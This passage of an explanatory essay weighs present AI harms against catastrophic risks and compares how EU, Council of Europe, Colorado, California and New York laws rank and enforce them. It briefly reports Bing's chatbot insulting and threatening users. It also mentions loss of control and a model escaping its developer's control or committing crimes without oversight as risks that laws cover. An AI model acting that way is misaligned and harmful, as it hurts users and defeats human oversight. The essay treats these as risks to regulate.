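| Disagreement leads to more surveillance | Partial; surveillance has grown, but not clearly for this reason |
| Surveillance silences critics | Better; a study of several societies linked self-censorship to AI surveillance |
| Silence makes a government impossible to remove | Mixed; some dictatorships last for decades, but others fall |
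| A crisis makes its rule permanent | None, because it has never happened |

As examples of the second link, Kasirzadeh cites a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society in Poland. These cases show that elected governments misuse surveillance, but not that confusion about facts was the reason. In Poland, the chain also ended soon afterwards, because the governing party lost power after the 2023 election.

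One objection to the last link is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread, but most economies recovered, so it doesn't support the claim that a collapse would be permanent.

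As in Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking, the probabilities multiply, so if each of the five links had a 50% chance of holding, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. But Kasirzadeh describes a web with many possible routes. If there were ten independent chains like this one, there would be about a 27% chance that at least one would hold completely. Real chains would share links, so the true figure would probably be lower. This helps explain how one person can find every story far-fetched while another finds the overall danger serious.

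She also answers the complaint that her model is too complicated to use. She says its complexity is an advantage because it leads regulators to monitor how problems in different sectors affect each other, much as financial regulators watch for risks that spread between banks. This is sensible advice, but she leaves the critical thresholds for later research to establish. Until they are known, a regulator could collect all the figures and still not know whether to be alarmed.

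The links also affect rankings. If the benefit-fraud score makes lasting tyranny slightly more likely, the regulator has an extra reason to act on it. But people could propose a tiny, unmeasured link of this kind for almost any harm, so the regulator should record the link next to the harm, with the evidence for each step, and leave it out of the harm's score until there is some basis for estimating its size.

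### Shared causes

Even if present harms don't lead to a catastrophe, both may have the same causes. Brauner and Chan (2023) argue this in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, and they reject the charge that it was a distraction. The first shared cause they name is that developers don't know how to build systems that reliably behave as intended. Their example is the hospital program that took patients' costs as a measure of their illness. The second is that competition and weak accountability encourage organisations to use such systems anyway. For this they cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users after the company rushed its release.

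AI's failure to follow instructions explains fewer present harms than some have suggested. Australia's Robodebt formula calculated welfare debts as the government intended, but the method was unlawful. Better methods for making AI follow instructions would not have helped the people Robodebt billed. Weak accountability explains much more of the harm. It let Robodebt continue for years, and it could also let a developer release a dangerous model.

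Brauner and Chan propose four remedies for both kinds of harm: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for making AI safe and studying its effects on society. Audits probably have the strongest claim to help with both. A law that lets outside experts inspect a system would be useful for both the benefit-fraud score and the unreleased model. But inspecting the score requires a statistician who can compare groups of claimants, while inspecting the model requires a biologist who can judge advice about pathogens, so sharing the legal power would save less staff time than it might seem.

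Both fields also struggle to establish what their tests measure. Among the 163 papers that engaged more deeply with the other field, about three-quarters from each field discussed what evidence a safety claim needs. Ethics researchers complain that many tests lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true may only detect whether the sentence contains a "not". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the fields' biggest opportunity to work together is a joint account of what such tests can show.

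### When one remedy causes another harm

Some measures reduce one kind of harm by increasing another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collect several examples:

- Filters that stop language models from producing abuse can make them biased against marginalised groups. A crude filter might block a slur, for instance, and with it a victim's account of being called one.
- Ghazi and colleagues proved that it is harder to train a system to be both private and robust than to achieve either alone. A private system reveals little about any person in its training data, and a robust one resists attempts to trick it.
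- When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can study it and no longer depend on the company. But criminals can use it too, and the developer can't take it back.

Surveillance may be the hardest case. Kasirzadeh recommends international monitoring of advanced AI development to guard against the decisive route, but surveillance is also one of the harms that build up on her accumulative route. Whether the monitoring adds to that harm depends on who is monitored.

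Suppose the regulator requires the developer in file C to scan all its users' conversations for attempts to make biological weapons. The developer has 100 million users, of whom 100 are dangerous. The scanner catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It therefore flags about 100,000 innocent people, and fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct. If the police questioned everyone flagged, the regulator would have repeated the harm in file B on a larger scale.

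Brauner and Chan make a narrower suggestion, that governments monitor who uses large amounts of computing power and for what purpose. This would mostly mean watching data centres and the companies that rent them, which intrudes on far fewer people. Governments could learn that somebody was training a powerful new model, but they probably wouldn't catch a terrorist who asks an existing model a few questions.

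## Turning priorities into law

A ranking of harms protects nobody until someone has a duty to act on it. Suppose the regulator ranks file B, the benefit-fraud score, first and persuades legislators to agree. They could change a lot by requiring welfare agencies to hear claimants before stopping their payments and to let them appeal, unless the law also exempts fraud checks. A law that only declares that agencies must treat claimants fairly would change little.

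To find out which harms a law puts first, it helps to ask five questions:

- What triggers the duty? It may be a use, such as hiring, or the number of users, or the computing power that went into a model.
- Who can complain? Some laws let victims sue, while others leave everything to one public official.
- What must they prove? A missing document is much easier to prove than discrimination or a lost election.
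- What is the penalty?
- When does the duty start, and does it cover systems already in use?

### Elections and public debate

The EU's Digital Services Act probably comes closest to a general law on harm to public knowledge. Article 34 makes very large platforms and search engines assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year. These risks include illegal content, damage to human rights, and "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" (quoted in Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they find.

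These duties apply to services that about 10% of the EU's population, or 45 million people, use each month. The voters' chatbot in file A would not have these duties because it has two million users, although that is more people than can vote in Slovenia. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and the duties start four months after a designation.

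The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if it shows that the company assessed a risk badly or did too little about it. It doesn't have to prove that anybody changed a vote. This suits harm to public knowledge, whose effects are hard to measure, and it means officials don't have to rule on which posts are true. But a company may write a long assessment and change very little. Users can complain to a national authority, but according to Peers, the courts have not settled whether users can sue a platform themselves.

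So far, much of the enforcement has concerned other harms:

- The Commission's first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading "verified" badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. The badges do bear on public knowledge, because they affected whom users trusted. The Commission approved X's plan to comply in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).
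- In November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok's feed. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes its concern about endless videos on sadness, isolation and body image. The alleged harm is to mental health, and TikTok disputes it.
- A preliminary finding against Meta, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, is about scam advertisements.

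The case closest to file A concerns TikTok and Romania's presidential election of November 2024. The Commission opened it after the Romanian authorities reported mass disinformation and the use of bots. Nearly two years later, the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). Sarah K names children's safety and addictive design as the themes of this year's enforcement in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), an explainer for a campaign group.

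This doesn't prove that the Commission cares less about elections, because it is easier to show that a feed keeps recommending videos about weight loss than that a company handled a covert political campaign badly. The Commission is also revising its election guidelines to deal with generative AI and recommender systems, and its notice *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act* set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for comments. But voters still have no decision ahead of the next election.

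### Bans and high-risk uses in the EU

One of the two main ways the EU's AI Act protects rights is by banning some practices outright. Article 5 prohibits, for example, using AI to predict from personality alone that someone will commit a crime, or to read employees' emotions at work. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

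Other uses are legal but "high-risk". These uses, listed in Annex III of the Act, include hiring, credit scoring, policing, migration and decisions to grant, reduce or withdraw public benefits. Developers must check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must also assess how such a system would affect people's rights before they use it. Supporters of this duty cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

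Whether a system qualifies depends on its purpose, so the fairly simple program in file B almost certainly does. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, so a charity could act for claimants who have never heard of the score. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, but each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies, and the agency in file B might pay nothing.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before the first of these dates and postponed both. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

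The lawmakers' reason was that the technical standards companies normally follow to show compliance were not finished, and that many countries had not yet set up the authorities that would check it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards.

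Older systems get even more time. If a developer has sold even one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The original Act set a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. The agency in file B could therefore run an old program for years, and would have a reason not to redesign it.

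Critics attack the Omnibus from both sides. More than 100 civil society groups opposed the Commission's wider package of digital reforms in 2025 as a retreat from fundamental rights. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the Act still requires too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". Both more or less agree that the delay solved nothing. This criticism is a little unfair if companies really had no standards to follow, but it will look right if the standards are still missing in late 2027.

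The Omnibus also strengthened some protections. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such material is a foreseeable, reproducible result and the developer has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Another change lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when other data would not be enough. This removes one obstacle to testing for discrimination but doesn't require anyone to test.

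### The Council of Europe's recommendation and treaty

The Council of Europe's 2020 recommendation on algorithmic systems covers more kinds of harm than most statutes, but it is not legally binding. It advises governments to assess how such systems affect human rights and to give people an effective way to contest decisions. Governments face no penalty for ignoring it, and people can't sue anyone for breaching it, though they may be able to cite it to support a claim under another law.

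The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have done so. It covers AI that public authorities use, or that companies use on their behalf, and lets each state choose how to deal with other uses by companies. States must give people enough information to challenge decisions that significantly affect their rights, and somewhere to complain. They must protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely, so the treaty also covers harm to public knowledge.

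The treaty sets no fines and creates no court. Instead, governments report to one another on what they have done. Its supporters can reasonably answer that heavy penalties would have attracted fewer countries. Its value to the claimants in file B depends almost entirely on what their own parliament does with it.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed an unusually broad American law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. It required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, homes, loans and similar matters, and to carry out impact assessments. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement in April and that the governor signed a replacement in May.

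Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A company that uses software to help decide who gets a job, for instance, must tell applicants so beforehand. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain the decision and what part the software played. The applicant can then correct false information and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the software and may not simply defer to it.

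The new law changes what the state has to prove. Under the 2024 law, the state could act against a company that took too little care to prevent discrimination, even if no victim had come forward. Under the new one, it can act against a company that gave no notice, explanation or review. Anyone who suspects discrimination has to use the older discrimination laws, under which both the employer and the software's developer may be liable. A company could therefore follow all the new rules and still use a biased program, though its victims would be much more likely to find out a program was involved.

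Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation first. Fines under the state's consumer law can reach $20,000 per violation, so the total could be large if a company fails to notify thousands of applicants. But legislators gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time, and with so little staff the department will miss many violations.

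The law covers public benefits, but its definition of a "consequential decision" leaves out activities relating to fraud prevention. In file B, a welfare agency could therefore argue that its fraud score is exempt, even though the score stops people's income. The law also excludes search and content moderation, as well as chatbots not intended for such decisions, so it would hardly apply to file A.

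PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes Colorado's change as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results. That description is hard to reconcile with the new law's text, which removes the duty aimed most directly at discriminatory results and adds disclosure duties. The case for the new law is practical. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* explains that businesses had complained about the cost of the earlier law's broad duties. A modest law in force may also protect more people than an ambitious one that a court has blocked.

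Some businesses still want more time. In October the attorney general said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least a year after the final rules appear. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, says enforcement is already suspended because of a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. However, the lawsuit challenged the 2024 law, so it may not stop enforcement of the new one in January.

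### The most capable models

The laws on large-scale risk mostly use computing power as their trigger, because a developer can measure it before release. They differ in what they count as a harm:

| Law | Trigger | Harm it covers | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Highly capable general-purpose models, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Large-scale damage to health, safety, security, rights or society | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
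| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | In the version legislators passed in 2025, at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

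Under the EU's rules, the developer in file C must test its model, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, but it does not need permission to release the model. Most of these duties are vague, so in July 2025 independent experts completed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. Developers who sign it must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes using a model to distort what large numbers of people believe, so the Code also covers some harm to public knowledge.

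Companies that build products on such a model can complain about it to the Commission, and a panel of scientists can warn the Commission. Members of the public who fear a catastrophe have no comparable role. This is understandable, since they usually can't inspect the model, but it makes oversight depend heavily on a few officials and the developer's own tests.

California's law relies mainly on public disclosure. A large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and must describe its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can seek fines, and can do so before any disaster occurs, because failing to file a required report or to follow the published plan is itself a violation. Employees can sue if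 the company punishes them for raising safety concerns.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill than SB 53. He argued that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how risky their use was, so the public might feel safe while a smaller model caused harm. SB 53 still applies based on size, but it mostly requires openness, which does less harm if the threshold is wrong. New York's governor also negotiated a weaker law, cutting the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Developers there will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Congress has passed no equivalent of either law.

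### Did rights have to wait?

In the EU, the answer is largely yes. The amendments postponed the main duties on high-risk uses but left those for the most capable models on schedule:

| Duty under the AI Act | Mainly protects | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list of banned practices | Rights | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Testing models with systemic risk | Health, safety, rights and society at large | August 2025 | Unchanged |
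| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Public knowledge | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on non-consensual sexual images | Rights | None | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and benefits | Rights | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | Physical safety | August 2027 | August 2028 |

In the United States, California's law on frontier models took effect on time, while Colorado weakened its planned duties and delayed them by eleven months. Colorado's new law will take effect on 1 January 2027, and AI Law Tracker gives the same date for New York's RAISE Act.

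The dates are weak evidence that lawmakers now rank catastrophe above discrimination. The EU also delayed rules on physical safety, and it added a ban that protects rights. The high-risk rules are also harder to introduce, because they apply to thousands of employers, banks and public agencies under 27 national systems, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable models and one body, the Commission, supervises those companies.

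Missing standards can't be the whole explanation. General-purpose models have no harmonised standards either, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The duties for those models still went ahead, with the Code of Practice as a substitute. Lawmakers could have tried something similar for hiring and benefits, though one code would have had to suit far more kinds of system.

Ranking harms by maximum fine gives a different order, with the worst rights violations first. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €700 million for a banned practice, €600 million for failing to deal with systemic risks on a platform, and €300 million for breaking the rules on either high-risk uses or the most capable models.

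Rights also had more legal protection to begin with. The Dutch authorities and the Australian courts dealt with their benefits scandals under existing law, which still applies to file B. There was much less law on dangerous AI models, so new statutes on them may simply fill a larger gap. But older laws mostly helped after the damage, often because victims had managed to find out what happened. The postponed duties were meant to expose such problems earlier. If a program wrongly stops 100 people's payments a month, it will do so to 1,600 people during a 16-month delay. Even if the new rules would have prevented only half of these mistakes, 800 people would wrongly lose payments because of the delay.

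### Slow harms and missing victims

California's definition of a catastrophe leaves out harms that build up gradually. If a model gave bad medical advice and 500 people died, one at a time, in different towns, their deaths wouldn't count towards the threshold of 50, because the law requires a single incident. The incident must also be of a particular kind, such as help with a weapon, a serious crime that the model commits without human oversight, or an escape from its developer's control. A gradual loss of expertise, or of people's influence over their governments, wouldn't meet the definition, however severe it became.

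There are good reasons for such a narrow definition. A developer can test whether its model helps someone make a weapon, but not whether society will depend too heavily on AI in 2050. Slow harms also come from many companies at once, so it would be hard to say which of them broke the law. The EU's definition is broader and includes damage to "society as a whole", but testing is likely to concentrate on the Code's four compulsory risks.

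Thresholds based on capability also miss harm from simple software. Australia's Robodebt scheme needed only a formula that averaged people's incomes. The AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it would probably not cover that formula. Colorado's definition is wider. It includes any technology that uses computation on personal data to help decide something about an individual, apart from listed exceptions such as calculators.

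Rights laws have the opposite problem, because most of their remedies belong to an identifiable person. Colorado's rights to an explanation and a review apply after an adverse decision about someone. The misled voters in file A have no decision to challenge, and none of them could show that the chatbot changed the election result. Courts insist on a victim because they decide particular disputes and because a company should be able to answer a specific accusation.

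Legislators can close part of this gap without abandoning that principle. They can let charities complain, as the AI Act does, or order regulators to re-examine random samples of decisions. For slow harms, they could make companies report yearly totals, such as deaths linked to their models' advice, and require a review when the total passes a limit. That would detect the 500 deaths in different towns, but someone would still have to decide how many of those people would have died without the model's advice.
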